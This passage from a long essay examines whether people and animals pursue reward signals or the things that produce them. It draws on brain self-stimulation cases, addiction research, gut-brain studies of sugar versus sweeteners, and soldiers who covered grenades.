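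When Heath let him control the stimulation, B-19 pressed the button about 1,500 times in three hours, or once every seven seconds. (Gizmodo gives the number as 850.) Accounts of how he felt differ. Moan and Heath (1972) wrote in *Septal stimulation for the initiation of heterosexual activity in a homosexual male* that he reached "an almost overwhelming euphoria and elation" and protested when they disconnected him. Scientific American's *New Pleasure Circuit Found in the Brain* quotes Heath's milder description of pleasure, alertness and warmth. But Kent Berridge, the neuroscientist who separated wanting from liking, went through the records in 2004 and found no sign that B-19 had ever said he felt great. The BBC's *The science of addiction* adds that B-19 expressed no delight, and that Heath wondered why.

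Heath wanted his treatment to work, so his description of euphoria would be stronger evidence if the patient, B-19, had said something similar. B-19's silence doesn't prove that he felt no pleasure, especially since he had electrodes in his brain and a psychiatrist watching him. The records also mention a compulsion to masturbate, which sounds more like an urge than satisfaction. He may have kept pressing because each press brought him closer to a satisfaction he never reached.

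Heath had already reported a clearer case in his 1963 paper, *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man*, which concluded from two patients that people will stimulate a site at a high rate for reasons other than pleasure. One patient had buttons for several sites, and the one he used most made him irritable. He said he kept pressing it because it almost brought back a memory that he was trying to recall. An observer who saw only the number of presses would have wrongly concluded that this button gave him the most pleasure.

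### The woman with the dial

*Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues, 1986) describes a 48-year-old woman with an electrode in her thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain. Surgeons had implanted it to relieve chronic pain, and she discovered that it also produced erotic sensations. She liked to run the device continuously at 75 per cent of its maximum and add short bursts at full strength, which increased her arousal but never produced an orgasm. *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (Mind Hacks, 2008) quotes the report at length.

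When her use was at its worst, she stimulated herself all day and neglected her family and hygiene. She developed an ulcer on the finger she used to turn the dial, and she tampered with the device to get more current. The stimulation sometimes disturbed her heartbeat. Over two years, her compulsive use was accompanied by attacks of anxiety and almost complete inactivity. At times she begged someone to limit her access, but she demanded the device back soon afterwards.

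Reward can make a person more likely to turn a dial even if they don't enjoy the result or have the reward signal in mind. This could explain why the woman kept turning hers as the pleasure became mixed with anxiety and ill health, when someone seeking pleasure would probably have lost interest. Her compulsion therefore shows that direct stimulation can take control of behaviour. It is weaker evidence about her aims, because whatever makes an action likely need not be the person's reason for doing it. She may also have wanted the sensation of arousal itself, much as the shopper may want a sweet taste.

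Two other patients, both described in The New York Review of Books, received stimulation that they didn't control. One was a young man whom doctors in Germany treated for obsessive-compulsive disorder with electrodes in the nucleus accumbens. At five volts he was euphoric but felt he was losing control. He asked for four, where he rated his happiness at ten out of ten, and his doctors settled on three. Someone who wanted the strongest possible signal would have asked for five, although four volts may have been as pleasant as the patient could imagine, without the fear of losing control.

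The second patient, a Dutchman known as Mr B, had electrodes in the same region. Six months after his treatment began, he heard Johnny Cash's "Ring of Fire" on the radio, and from then on he listened to nothing but Johnny Cash. He lost interest whenever the battery ran down and regained it when the power returned. Because the current flowed whatever he did, he had no action of his own to associate with it, and he came to want Cash's music instead. This is one case with an unknown mechanism, but it is hard to explain as a search for the signal, because he was already receiving it.

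### Wanting a drug that no longer pleases

The philosopher Richard Holton and Berridge apply a similar idea to addiction in *Addiction Between Compulsion and Choice* (2013). They argue that an addict's desire is for the drug itself and needn't depend on expecting pleasure. They reject the view that drugs exaggerate prediction errors and so leave a false memory of pleasure. On that view, the addict wants pleasure and mistakenly believes that the drug will provide it.

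Their evidence includes an experiment by Cindy Wyvell. Her rats had learned that pressing a lever earned sugar and, in separate sessions, that a certain sound meant free sugar. She injected a tiny amount of amphetamine into some of the rats' brains, which increased dopamine release, and then played the sound to all of them with no sugar available. The treated rats pressed the lever more than four times as often as before the sound, and over 50 per cent more than the untreated rats. The extra pressing stopped when the sound did. The amphetamine hadn't increased their signs of enjoying sugar, and without the sound they worked no harder than the others.

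These rats already had extra dopamine, which made them work for sugar when the sound reminded them of it. They weren't working for more dopamine, because the lever gave them no amphetamine. Expected pleasure doesn't explain the result well either, because it is hard to see why a familiar sound would briefly convince a rat that sugar tastes better than it remembered.

Holton and Berridge suggest a mechanism with two parts. The first registers how good a sample of food is and adjusts the animal's lasting desire for that kind of food. The second turns the lasting desire into a felt one when the food or its cue appears. The animal doesn't have to believe anything about how good the food is. A drug that acts directly on the first part would create a strong lasting desire for the drug, even if the drug did the animal no good.

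This would explain why people relapse long after withdrawal is over, sometimes while thinking the drug is nasty and worthless. Fear of withdrawal can't be the main reason, since cocaine is highly addictive and its withdrawal symptoms are fairly mild. Ignorance can't be the main reason either, because former addicts know better than anyone what harm the drug will do them, yet they are more likely to take it than people who never started.

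The account explains substitution less well. Many people with an addiction will switch to another drug of the same kind, or from snorting to injecting, which suggests that they care about the effect as well as the substance. They may want the state the drug produces, but wanting an experience needn't mean wanting the reward signal.

### How often a drug takes hold

Most people who try an addictive drug don't become dependent on it. In *Comparative epidemiology of dependence on tobacco, alcohol, controlled substances, and inhalants* (1994), Anthony, Warner and Kessler used a national survey in the United States to estimate how many users had ever been dependent: about 23 per cent for heroin, 17 per cent for cocaine and 32 per cent for tobacco. The heroin figure may be too low because a household survey misses people who are in prison or homeless. On the other hand, people who are willing to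 try heroin may be more vulnerable to dependence than everyone else.

A few doses are enough to make someone want a drug again, as Byrnes points out, but these rates suggest that many people who feel that pull don't become dependent. Trying a strong reward once doesn't usually replace what a person already cared about.

The sociologist Lee Robins studied addiction among US Army enlisted men who came home from Vietnam in 1971. Heroin had been cheap, pure and easy to find there. About a third of the men had tried it, and roughly one in five said they had been addicted to opiates. In *Vietnam veterans' rapid recovery from heroin addiction* (1993), she reported that only 5 per cent of the addicted men became addicted again within ten months of returning, and 12 per cent within three years. About half of the addicted men used heroin again after coming home, mostly without becoming readdicted.

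When these men went home, they left behind the places and people that had reminded them of heroin, and Holton and Berridge note that such cues typically trigger relapse. Heroin also cost more at home and carried a greater risk of arrest. The men had jobs and families to think about, and no war to escape from. A man who wanted as much reward as possible might well have used heroin in Vietnam and given it up at home, so the study doesn't rule out as-if maximisation. It does count against the idea that someone who has learned to trigger the signal directly will keep doing so wherever he is.

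Other recoveries look similar. Holton and Berridge report that most addicts quit by their mid-thirties, often with little help. Airline pilots and anaesthetists who have been caught using drugs, and who will lose their jobs if they fail a random test, are remarkably good at stopping. William James quoted an alcoholic who said he would walk through cannon fire to reach a keg of rum, but Holton and Berridge reply that real addicts go around the cannon fire or wait for a lull.

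### Money, saccharin and another rat

Laboratory experiments show more directly how a drug compares with other rewards. In *Alternative reinforcers differentially modify cocaine self-administration by humans* (2000), Hart, Haney and colleagues let experienced crack users choose several times in a session between a dose of smoked cocaine and five dollars, in cash or as a voucher for goods. The users often turned down the cocaine, especially when the dose was small, and they did so more often for cash than for vouchers. This is partly because cash can buy anything, including cocaine, so some users may only have been postponing the drug.

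Rats often prefer other rewards to cocaine. In *Intense Sweetness Surpasses Cocaine Reward* (2007), Lenoir, Serre and colleagues made rats choose between a lever that delivered cocaine into a vein and one that gave access to water sweetened with saccharin. Ninety-four per cent of the rats preferred the saccharin. Larger doses of cocaine didn't reverse the preference, and it appeared even in rats whose cocaine use had escalated. Rats also preferred sugar water to cocaine, so saccharin's lack of calories didn't explain its appeal.

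In *Volitional social interaction prevents drug addiction in rat models* (2018), Venniro, Zhang and colleagues offered rats a choice between a drug and a short time with another rat. The rats, including those that met the researchers' criteria for addiction, consistently chose company over methamphetamine or heroin. They chose the drug more often if the other rat appeared only after a delay or if choosing company brought a foot shock.

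These results seem to contradict Routtenberg and Lindy's, in which rats chose direct stimulation over food. An electrode may deliver a stronger or faster reward than an intravenous drug, and Venniro's delays suggest that speed matters. Routtenberg and Lindy's rats could also get stimulation once or twice a second, with each pulse perhaps leading to the next, whereas the rats in the drug studies made separate choices between one dose and one alternative. In many earlier drug experiments, the cage contained little besides a drug lever, so heavy use may partly reflect the lack of anything better to do.

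The rats could still have been maximising a reward signal if sweetness and company produce more of it than cocaine does, but that signal probably isn't dopamine. Cocaine keeps dopamine active for longer by slowing its reabsorption, so it should raise dopamine more than a sip of sweet water does. If the rats had been seeking as much dopamine as they could get, they should have chosen the cocaine.

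### What a refusal means

Many people who have never taken heroin believe it would feel wonderful but don't want to try it. One interpretation is that they have aims the drug would defeat. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) says he avoids methamphetamine for this reason, because addiction would stop him valuing his health and the people close to him. Like Turner's dog lover, he judges that outcome by what he cares about now. Tomasik attributes the difference to when the agent evaluates the drug. It looks excellent by the values the agent will have after taking it, but may look disastrous by the values the agent has beforehand.

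On the other reading, someone who refuses a drug is only predicting that it will bring less reward in total. Suppose a drug adds 30 points of reward a month for a year, then takes away 10 points a month for the next ten years. The total is 360 − 1,200 = −840, so a patient maximiser refuses. If each month counts for only 90 per cent as much as the month before, the first year is worth about +215 and the next ten years about −28, so a less patient maximiser accepts. Economists who treat addiction as an ordinary choice often describe addicts as people who discount the future steeply in this way. The same calculation could explain why the pilot gives up drinking when his job depends on it.

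Relapse is hard to explain with the forecasting account. Someone who takes a drug that she expects to be worthless and ruinous isn't following her forecast. One could assume that she has a hidden forecast, but the only evidence for it would be that she took the drug. Steep discounting of the future doesn't help much if she expects no pleasure even in the next few minutes. Relapse doesn't show that she is aiming at the reward signal either. Holton and Berridge describe addictive desire as closer to an intention than to one consideration among others, because it leads to action unless something stops it.

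Efforts to quit fit the first reading more naturally, but they don't prove it. The woman with the dial asked others to restrict her when she could have kept stimulating herself. She may have missed her family, or wanted to escape the anxiety the stimulation brought. People addicted to heroin sometimes take the medicine naltrexone to block the effects of any heroin they use later. A mother who does this might want to look after her children, or might expect a better life for herself once she is clean.

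A different offer would help to separate these possibilities. Suppose her doctor could guarantee her a lifetime supply of a heroin-like drug that was cheap, safe and always pleasant, but would make her indifferent to her children. If she had been avoiding heroin only because it made her miserable in the long run, she should now accept. If she still chose the naltrexone, she would be giving up reward that she believed was available, unless the thought of her children was so painful that she couldn't keep taking the drug until the pain stopped.

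## Artificial sweeteners

Electrodes and heroin are unusual, but most people have tasted something that activates part of a reward circuit without providing the usual benefit. People buy saccharin, sucralose and acesulfame K, so they seem to want the sweet taste that activates the circuit rather than the nutrient that usually comes with it. A bolder version of the argument is that they want the reward signal itself, and sweetness is just an easy way to get it.

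A sweetener shows that the circuit responds to sweetness, whereas evolution favoured finding enough energy to survive and breed. The argument confuses this gap with a second one, between what the circuit responds to and what the person wants, which a sweetener doesn't demonstrate.

Either gap can exist without the other. Someone whose circuit responded only to energy the body could use might still aim at the signal, and would then be interested in an electrode that produced it. A father whose circuit responds to anything sweet might put sweetener instead of sugar in his children's porridge. The sweetener fools his circuit, but he is aiming to protect their teeth, not to produce the signal.

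### What evolution missed

Sweeteners are a less clear failure by evolution's standard than they seem. Extra energy doesn't always help people reproduce, and it can harm someone who already eats too much. *The Impact of Caloric and Non-Caloric Sweeteners on Food Intake* describes sweeteners as a response to rising rates of overweight, a way for people to enjoy a sweet taste without the calories of a sugary drink. Diet drinks may well be better than sugared ones for some people's health, and perhaps for their evolutionary fitness. Contraception is a clearer case of people separating a reward from what evolution favoured, since it directly reduces the number of children they have.

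The circuit doesn't simply respond to the amount of nutrient, either. Ice cream is about 20 per cent sugar and 10 per cent fat. Our ancestors could have mixed equal parts honey and animal fat, which would be about 41 per cent sugar and 50 per cent fat, but that mixture is far less popular than ice cream. Ice cream is appealing partly because it is cold, and one couldn't have predicted its appeal just from knowing that sugar and fat contain energy.

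### Mice that can't taste sugar

Sugar acts on the gut as well as the tongue. Table sugar, or sucrose, splits there into glucose and fructose, and a transporter called SGLT1 carries the glucose into cells of the gut wall. Some of these cells signal to the vagus nerve, which runs up to the brainstem. Researchers worked out much of this in mice by removing one pathway, taste or gut, and testing what the animals could still learn from the other.

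de Araujo, Oliveira-Maia and colleagues (2008), in *Food reward in the absence of taste receptor signaling*, studied mice that lacked TRPM5, a protein that taste cells need in order to pass on sweetness. After some experience of both, these sweet-blind mice drank more sugar water than plain water. Scientific American's *Sensing Sweets Without Taste* puts the time this took at about ten minutes. Sucrose also raised dopamine in their brains.

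The researchers then repeated the experiment with sucralose. Scientific American reports that normal mice drank more sucralose than water, but the sweet-blind mice did not. So the sweet-blind mice had learned to want sugar because of something that happened after they swallowed it, which did not happen with sucralose. They hadn't merely come to like any drink that differed from water.

A commentary in the same journal, *Tasteless Food Reward* (2008), attributed the preference entirely to calories. But sucrose and sucralose differ in more than calories, and a later experiment separated the effect of sugar's energy from that of the sugar molecule.

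### A sweetener for the gut

*The Gut-Brain Axis Mediates Sugar Preference* (Tan, Sisti et al., 2020) reports an experiment in which mice chose between glucose and the artificial sweetener acesulfame K, at strengths that made the two equally attractive. The mice drank both at about the same rate at first, but by 48 hours they drank almost nothing but glucose. Mice without working sweet receptors made the same switch, so the mice didn't switch because glucose tasted better.

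Tan and colleagues then replaced the glucose with MDG, a similar molecule that SGLT1 also carries but that the body can't use for energy. The mice came to prefer MDG to the sweetener too. They didn't develop a preference for fructose or mannose, which provide energy but which SGLT1 doesn't carry.

| Substance | Activates the gut's glucose pathway | Provides energy | Creates a learned preference in mice |
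|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| MDG | Yes | No | Yes |
| Fructose | No | Yes | No |
| Acesulfame K | No | No | No |

The learned preference matches the second column, not the third. MDG acts on the gut roughly as saccharin acts on the tongue. The sweet-blind mice of 2008 may therefore have been responding to the glucose in their sucrose, rather than to its calories as the commentary had assumed.

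This also changes the argument about evolution. The gut pathway corrects a mistake that the tongue alone would make, since a mouse with both ends up ignoring the sweetener. But it uses a second detector that responds to one particular molecule, presumably because few foods contain anything like MDG. A sweetener that activated both the tongue and the gut would fool the circuit more thoroughly than diet cola does. Tan and colleagues suggest that chemists could develop such sweeteners, and hope that they would satisfy people's craving for sugar.

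### Switching the pathway off and on

Glucose in a mouse's gut activates neurons in the caudal nucleus of the solitary tract, a part of the brainstem that receives signals from the vagus nerve. Cutting the vagus nerves eliminated this response. Tan and colleagues then used a gene for tetanus toxin to stop the sugar-activated neurons from transmitting signals. The six treated mice still preferred both sugar and sweetener to water, but never learned to prefer sugar to the sweetener, even in long tests. *Sweet Taste Is Complex* concludes from these results that inborn attraction to sweetness and learned preference for sugar depend on different circuits.

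The researchers also did the reverse, giving another group of mice an artificial receptor that let the drug clozapine activate these neurons. Each mouse could choose between a cherry and a grape drink, one much sweeter than the other. The researchers added clozapine to the one it liked less, which contained no sugar. The drug did not make it any sweeter, but the drink's share rose from 18 to 61 per cent on average over two days. In mice without the artificial receptor, the share stayed at about 20 per cent.

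These mice may have wanted the grape drink itself rather than the activity it caused in their brainstems. Like the rats that ran to Olds's pedal, they could have learned to want it without knowing about the neurons it activated.

The vagus nerve may not be the only route. *Learning of food preferences* notes that, in several studies, animals still learned to prefer flavours that came with glucose after the nerve's branches below the diaphragm were cut. Glucose in the blood is an obvious alternative route. However, Tan and colleagues prevented the preference by silencing the sensory neurons of the vagus nerve.

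In *The preference for sugar over sweetener depends on a gut sensor cell* (2022), Buchanan, Rupprecht and colleagues looked for the cells in the gut wall that start the signal. They suspected neuropod cells, which connect directly to neurons of the vagus nerve, and bred mice in which light of a certain colour silenced these cells. Ordinary optical fibres pierced the gut, so they built one flexible enough to stay inside a living animal.

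The mice already consistently preferred sucrose to sucralose. In a one-hour test with a light silencing their neuropod cells, their preference for sucrose was 58.9 per cent, compared with 90.8 per cent in littermates whose cells didn't respond to the light. The total amount they drank hardly changed. Without the light, their usual preference returned. Other mice, given only sucralose to drink, drank more of it when the researchers activated their neuropod cells.

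The speed of the drop is surprising if the gut signal is only a reward. These mice had learned that one drink was better, and a learned value should take several disappointing drinks to wear off. Buchanan and colleagues suggest that the mice still preferred sugar but could no longer tell which drink contained it. In that case, the gut signal would help mice tell the drinks apart, as a taste or smell does, as well as making one of them attractive. Silencing it would remove both effects at once.

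Buchanan and colleagues also found that sucralose, saccharin and acesulfame K in the gut all excited the vagus nerve, although sucralose did so through a different receptor and chemical messenger from sugar. Of 54 vagal neurons, about 41 per cent responded only to sucrose, 22 per cent only to sucralose, and none to both. Tan and colleagues had found that fewer than 1 per cent of the neurons that responded to glucose also responded to acesulfame K. The two results are compatible if sweeteners act mainly on neurons that don't respond to sugar, and those neurons do little to create a preference.

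### Bitter sugar

FoodNavigator's *Craving for calories trump taste in brain’s battle for nutrients* (2016) describes an experiment on what happens when two possible sources of reward, sweetness and glucose, conflict. Tellez and colleagues gave hungry mice a bitter drink. The mice drank much more of it when drinking triggered a dose of sugar than when it triggered a dose of sweetener.

The two kinds of reward seemed to involve different parts of the striatum. Tellez and colleagues spoiled the taste of a sweetener while infusing sugar into the stomach. According to the Brazilian news agency Agência FAPESP, dopamine release then fell in the lower (ventral) striatum but rose in the upper (dorsal) striatum. Destroying dopamine-sensitive cells in the dorsal striatum weakened sugar's effect in getting mice to drink something unpleasant, but destroying them in the ventral striatum did not.

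The experiment suggests that hungry animals will put up with a bad taste when sugar follows it. This fits Berridge's distinction between wanting and liking, because a mouse can work for a drink it presumably doesn't enjoy. Ferreira, one of the researchers, took the result to mean that a sweet tooth may be a craving for calories and not for sweetness. That goes too far, because mice are attracted to sweeteners from the start, and the later MDG results suggest that the sugar molecule itself matters more than the energy it provides.

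A related experiment changed the dopamine signal itself. *Hypothalamic melanin concentrating hormone neurons communicate the nutrient value of sugar* describes earlier work by the same team, in which mice normally preferred sucrose to sucralose. They chose sucralose, which has no calories, only when the researchers also used light to activate their dopamine neurons. The extra dopamine activity made up for the missing sugar.

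This is good evidence for as-if maximisation in mice that have tried both options. It is weaker evidence about their aims, for the same reason as with the grape drink. It also has no close parallel in people who drink diet cola, because they don't get an added burst of dopamine with the drink. The logic of these experiments implies that a person who has tried both kinds of cola should gradually come to choose the sugared one.

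### Sips in the scanner

It is uncertain whether the gut pathway influences people as strongly as it influences mice. Charles Zuker, who led the work with Tan, believes that people have essentially the same pathway, according to the Howard Hughes Medical Institute. Buchanan and colleagues grew tissue from one human donor's gut and found that it released the chemical messenger glutamate in response to sucrose but not sucralose. Neither Zuker's view nor the tissue result shows how the pathway affects people's behaviour. *Do Nonnutritive Sweeteners Alter Appetite and Food Preferences in Children?* similarly notes that children's food choices may not depend on the mechanisms that researchers have found in rodents.

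The psychiatrist Guido Frank and colleagues scanned the brains of 12 healthy women while they tasted sucrose or sucralose. The women had rated both at a range of strengths beforehand, and the team matched the solutions. *Sucrose activates human taste pathways differently from artificial sweetener* (2008) reports that both activated the main taste pathways, but sucrose produced a stronger response in several other areas, including the striatum and the anterior insula. Yet the women couldn't tell the two apart, according to Scientific American.

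Scientific American's *Tricking Taste Buds but Not the Brain* concludes that sweeteners are less rewarding to the brain than sugar. That is plausible, but the scans recorded blood oxygen in 12 people, and a stronger response in the striatum doesn't necessarily mean more reward. The difference in response also may not have come from the gut, because two substances can taste the same to a person and still stimulate the nerves of the tongue a little differently.

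Later studies don't give a simple ranking of sugar and sweeteners. *Low Calorie Sweeteners Differ in Their Physiological Effects in Humans* describes a study in which sugared orangeade produced a larger response in the striatum and an artificially sweetened version produced a larger response in the amygdala. It also cites evidence that sucralose activates the caudate, part of the striatum, more than sucrose does. If we measured reward by activity in the striatum, whether sugar or sweetener seemed more rewarding would depend on which part we chose.

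People who often use sweeteners may also learn that sweetness no longer predicts energy. *Amygdala response to sucrose consumption is inversely related to artificial sweetener use* (2012) reports that, among 26 people, those who used more sweetener had a weaker response to sucrose in the amygdala. This is what one would expect if their brains had learned to expect less energy from a sweet taste. But the correlation can't show which came first, and people with a weaker response to sugar may find sweeteners easier to accept.

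### Sucralose, sucrose and water

The largest of these imaging studies measured blood flow in the hypothalamus, which helps to control hunger. In *Non-caloric sweetener effects on brain appetite regulation*, Chakravartti, Jann and colleagues (2025) tested 75 adults aged 18 to 35, of whom 28 had a healthy weight, 24 were overweight and 23 had obesity. In separate sessions and in random order, each participant drank 300 millilitres of plain water, water with 75 grams of sucrose, and water with enough sucralose to taste equally sweet. The researchers scanned them before each drink and about 10 and 35 minutes after it. For up to two hours, they also took blood samples and asked participants how hungry they felt.

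Blood flow in the lateral (outer) hypothalamus was higher after sucralose than after either sucrose or water. Participants also felt hungrier after sucralose than after sucrose, but no hungrier than after water, so the trial gives little reason to think that diet drinks make people hungry. The sucrose drink contained 75 grams of sugar, about 300 kilocalories, which would be expected to reduce hunger.

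Sucrose raised blood glucose, and larger rises were associated with lower blood flow in the middle of the hypothalamus. Sucralose did neither. So the human brain responds differently to the two drinks after a person swallows them. But blood flow in the hypothalamus is at best a marker of hunger, and Chakravartti and colleagues didn't measure reward or ask which drink people wanted again. They also studied single drinks, whereas the mice in Tan's experiment needed a day or two to change their preference.

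Among people with a healthy weight, blood flow in the lateral hypothalamus was 0.106 units higher after sucralose than after sucrose (standard error 0.048). Among people with obesity, it was 0.046 units higher (standard error 0.051). Only the first difference is statistically significant, but that isn't good evidence that the effect depends on weight. The two differences are only 0.060 units apart, with a standard error of about 0.070, so chance could easily have produced the gap.

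An earlier paper from the same trial, *Obesity and Sex Related Associations With Differential Effects of Sucralose vs Sucrose* (2021), looked at how 74 of the participants responded to images and other reminders of high-calorie food. Kathleen Page's team thought that women and people with obesity might be especially sensitive to the difference between the drinks. The participants also ate from a buffet, where, according to Physician's Weekly, the men ate about as many calories after sucralose as after sucrose. Since the sugared drink contained about 300 kilocalories, they consumed roughly 300 fewer in total on the sucralose day.

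Other evidence suggests instead that sweeteners reduce appetite. In *Impacts of Acute Sucralose and Glucose on Brain Activity during Food Decisions*, people bid money for foods about 55 minutes after a drink. Those who had drunk sucralose showed less activity in brain areas that respond to food than those who had drunk water. They also bid slightly less, although this difference fell just short of statistical significance. Sweeteners may raise hunger at first and reduce it later, or neither effect may be large enough to matter.

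### Where the missing calories go

These studies of appetite matter because someone who drinks diet cola may not be giving up the calories. If she saves 150 kilocalories by choosing it and then eats 150 more at dinner, she has had both the sweetness and the energy, so her intake over the day is no evidence that she prefers taste to food. If she eats only 50 more, she has given up 100 kilocalories.

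Long-term studies of body weight indirectly show how much people compensate. According to a summary by Chakravartti and colleagues, observational studies that follow people over time have linked sweeteners with weight gain, while randomised trials have found no effect or a benefit. The trials are better evidence because people often start using sweeteners when they are gaining weight, so researchers who only observe people may mistake the cause of sweetener use for its effect.

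*Chronic Intake of Commercial Sweeteners Induces Changes in Feeding Behavior* mentions a 10-week trial in which people who received a mixture of sweeteners lost an average of 1.2 kilograms, while people who received sucrose gained 1.4. The sucrose group took in 2 grams of sucrose a day per kilogram of body weight, which is 160 grams, or about 640 kilocalories, for an 80-kilogram person. If they had cut the same number of calories from other foods, their weight should have stayed about the same, so they evidently compensated only in part.

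Francesco Branca, the World Health Organization's director for nutrition and food safety, said that replacing sugar with sweeteners doesn't help with weight control in the long term (quoted in BeverageDaily's *Do sweeteners increase appetite?*, 2025). A 10-week trial can't rule this out, because people may compensate more for the missing calories as the months pass or return to their old eating habits.

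Andersen, Kjølbæk and colleagues (2026), in *Acute and Prolonged Effects of Sweeteners and Sweetness Enhancers*, describe the evidence on appetite as unclear. Their study belongs to SWEET, a project in which people lost weight for two months and then tried to keep it off, with or without sweeteners in their diet. The researchers compared a drink sweetened with acesulfame K and cyclamate with water in 26 participants at the start, after the weight loss, and after four months of maintenance. Repeating the test matters because people who consume sweeteners for months have time to learn what sweetness now predicts, as Tan's mice did in two days.

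These trials measure what sweeteners do to people, not why people use them. If Branca is right, a dieter who buys diet cola for ten years won't lose weight, but she may have been buying it for that purpose the whole time, in the mistaken belief that it would work. A man who drinks it because he likes the taste may lose weight without caring whether he does.

### Why not buy the sugar?

Someone who wanted to maximise their reward signal would usually choose a sugary drink over a diet one. Sugar is easy to buy, and it produces the same sweet taste plus, if people resemble mice, a second reward from the gut. A person who cared only about taste would have no reason to prefer either drink, as long as they couldn't tell the two apart.

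The person who deliberately picks the diet version therefore cares about the nutrient enough to avoid it. Many people buy it because it lacks the calories, whereas the original argument was that they overlook this in their pursuit of sweetness. A person with diabetes who wants to keep his blood sugar down is an even clearer case, since the drink he turned down is just as sweet.

Someone who thinks people maximise reward can reply that being slim brings rewards too, such as approval, and that the shopper expects these to outweigh the reward that sugar in her gut would have produced. This may be true of some people. But as with the tortured prisoner, it explains her choice only if we can estimate those rewards without looking at what she buys.

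Many people have tried both kinds of cola and go on drinking the diet one for years, which is a modest problem for as-if maximisation. Mice in a two-bottle test don't choose a drink to control their weight, as people may, and the gut's contribution may be much weaker in people. Habit could also keep people drinking the less rewarding cola, because they rarely buy the other one and so have few chances to notice the difference.

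One experiment could distinguish several of these accounts. Researchers would give people either sugared or artificially sweetened cola for a few weeks, in cans labelled "diet" or "regular" regardless of the contents. If people's later choices depended mainly on the contents, they would be learning from the gut much as mice do. If their choices depended mainly on the label, they would be acting on what they believed the drink contained. If the drinks tasted the same, someone choosing for taste alone would ignore both. The researchers would have to exclude people with diabetes and tell participants about the false labels afterwards.

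### Pizza but no pleasure

Turner's choice between eating pizza without enjoying it and feeling the pleasure without eating the pizza looks like a more general form of the choice between sugar and sweetener. The experiments on sugar suggest that both options are more complicated than they sound.

"Pleasure but no pizza" could mean a perfect imitation that is hot, smells of cheese and provides no nourishment, or it could mean the pleasure alone, with nothing in the mouth. The pleasure alone might appeal to someone aiming at the signal but not to someone aiming at the conditions, who would not want the device in the empty room either. Diet cola is like the imitation, because the drinker does taste something sweet. Its popularity is therefore not evidence that people would want the pleasure alone.

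"Pizza but no pleasure" is harder to arrange than Turner's description suggests. Turner expects really hungry people to choose it, and the hungry mice that drank a bitter liquid to get sugar seem to have made the same choice. But the sugar still raised dopamine in the dorsal striatum, so the mice had given up a pleasant taste but not reward. If the human gut works the same way, a hungry person who ate tasteless pizza would still receive a reward signal after swallowing it, and her choice wouldn't show that she wanted food for its own sake.

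To separate the food from the reward, we would have to remove the gut's contribution too, as Tan and colleagues did in mice. Nobody will do this to a person, but illness sometimes has a similar effect. A patient who feels sick during chemotherapy may get nothing from a meal except nausea, and still finish it because she wants to keep her strength up. She is aiming at her own recovery and using what she knows about food to reach it. Feinberg's reply about Lincoln's peace of mind would also apply to the objection that hope is her reward for each mouthful.

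People who choose the imitation may also have mixed reasons. Turner's offer doesn't mention calories, so someone on a diet might choose the pleasure without the pizza partly to avoid gaining weight. She would still look like a pleasure-seeker in his test. It would help to ask the same people twice, once with ordinary pizza and once with pizza that could never make them gain weight. Those who switched to real pizza when offered the second kind had been avoiding the calories.

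### The dieter at the café

The idea that people aim at the conditions for reward only partly fits a dieter who wants something sweet and also wants to weigh less. It fits her desire for sweetness well. She wants a certain taste, and a perfect imitation of sugar gives her all of it, so she wouldn't feel cheated to learn that it wasn't sugar.

Her weight is different. If she wanted only the pleasant experiences of weighing less, she should be content with a bathroom scale that always read three kilograms too low, provided she never found out. Most people trying to lose weight would object to the scale, and not only because their friends might notice. They want to be lighter or healthier, and a false reading would stop them from doing anything about their weight. Some dieters care mainly about compliments, and for them a flattering friend might be enough. She may drink the same can of cola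 to experience its taste, to have the body she wants and to gain the approval she hopes it will bring.

Suppose a woman who orders diet cola learns that her usual café has been serving her ordinary cola for a month. She enjoyed every glass, perhaps a little more than usual. If sweetness was all she wanted, she has lost nothing and can go on drinking it. If she is angry and finds another café, she wanted something besides the taste.

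## People who gave their lives or organs for others

Someone who picks the wrong cola loses very little. A soldier who covers a grenade usually loses all the reward he would have received in the rest of his life, so his choice is a much harder test of the claim that people maximise reward. People who give a kidney to a stranger risk far less, but they have plenty of time to consider the decision.

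### Soldiers who covered grenades

On Easter Sunday 1967, Douglas Dickey, a 20-year-old US Marine, was fighting near Vietnam's Demilitarized Zone. According to HistoryNet, he threw himself on a live grenade and pulled a second one underneath him, saving five other Marines.

Michael Monsoor, a 25-year-old Navy SEAL, died in a similar way on a rooftop in Iraq in 2006. RealClearWire's *Remembering a Death in Battle* (2024) reports that he had time to look at a teammate before he threw himself on the grenade, and that two others lived. According to his Medal of Honor citation, he was the only one who could have escaped the blast. His father, George, doubted the official story at first because he knew the military had sometimes presented its own mistakes as heroism. He came to believe it after inviting his son's teammates to Thanksgiving dinner and listening to them, though they couldn't tell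 him what Michael was thinking.

Citations often also describe a soldier's thoughts. Staff Sergeant Cooley, in the Second World War, had armed a grenade to throw at a machine gun when six enemy soldiers rushed him. According to his citation, in the 25th Infantry Division Association's *World War II*, he knew that he couldn't get rid of it without injuring his own men, who were mixed up with the enemy, so he covered the grenade with his body. Cooley survived with severe wounds and could have told the army what he was thinking, but in most cases the writer had to guess. DVIDS's *Marine veteran Kyle Carpenter* (2014) contains the official summary for Carpenter, who shielded another Marine on a rooftop in Afghanistan in 2010 and also survived. His body absorbed most of the blast, which blew a cone-shaped hole down through the roof. This is good evidence of where he was, but not of the "total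 disregard for his own personal safety" that the summary also mentions.

The sociologist Joseph Blake studied deaths like these in *Death by Hand Grenade* (1978) and classed them as altruistic suicide, Émile Durkheim's term for suicide by people so closely tied to a group that their own lives matter little to them in comparison. A separate analysis of 125 heroic deaths in Medal of Honor records found them more common among non-commissioned officers than commissioned ones, and among elite troops than in less close-knit units. Close ties could increase a soldier's love for his comrades, but also his fear of letting them down.

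### The Marine with the day sack

Matthew Croucher, a British Royal Marine, survived and described his thinking in detail. On a night patrol in Afghanistan in February 2008, he walked into a tripwire and heard the lever fly off a grenade. In an interview quoted in Britain at War's *Hero of the Month* (2013), he recalls thinking he had three to five seconds and nowhere to take cover. He shouted a warning, threw his day sack on the grenade and lay back on it, so that his helmet and body armour would face the blast. The pack took much of the force, and he escaped with concussion, perforated eardrums, cuts and bruises.

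On this account, Croucher was trying to save himself as well as the men behind him, though The Independent's *George Cross for the soldier who threw himself on a grenade* quotes him as saying that he hadn't expected to live.

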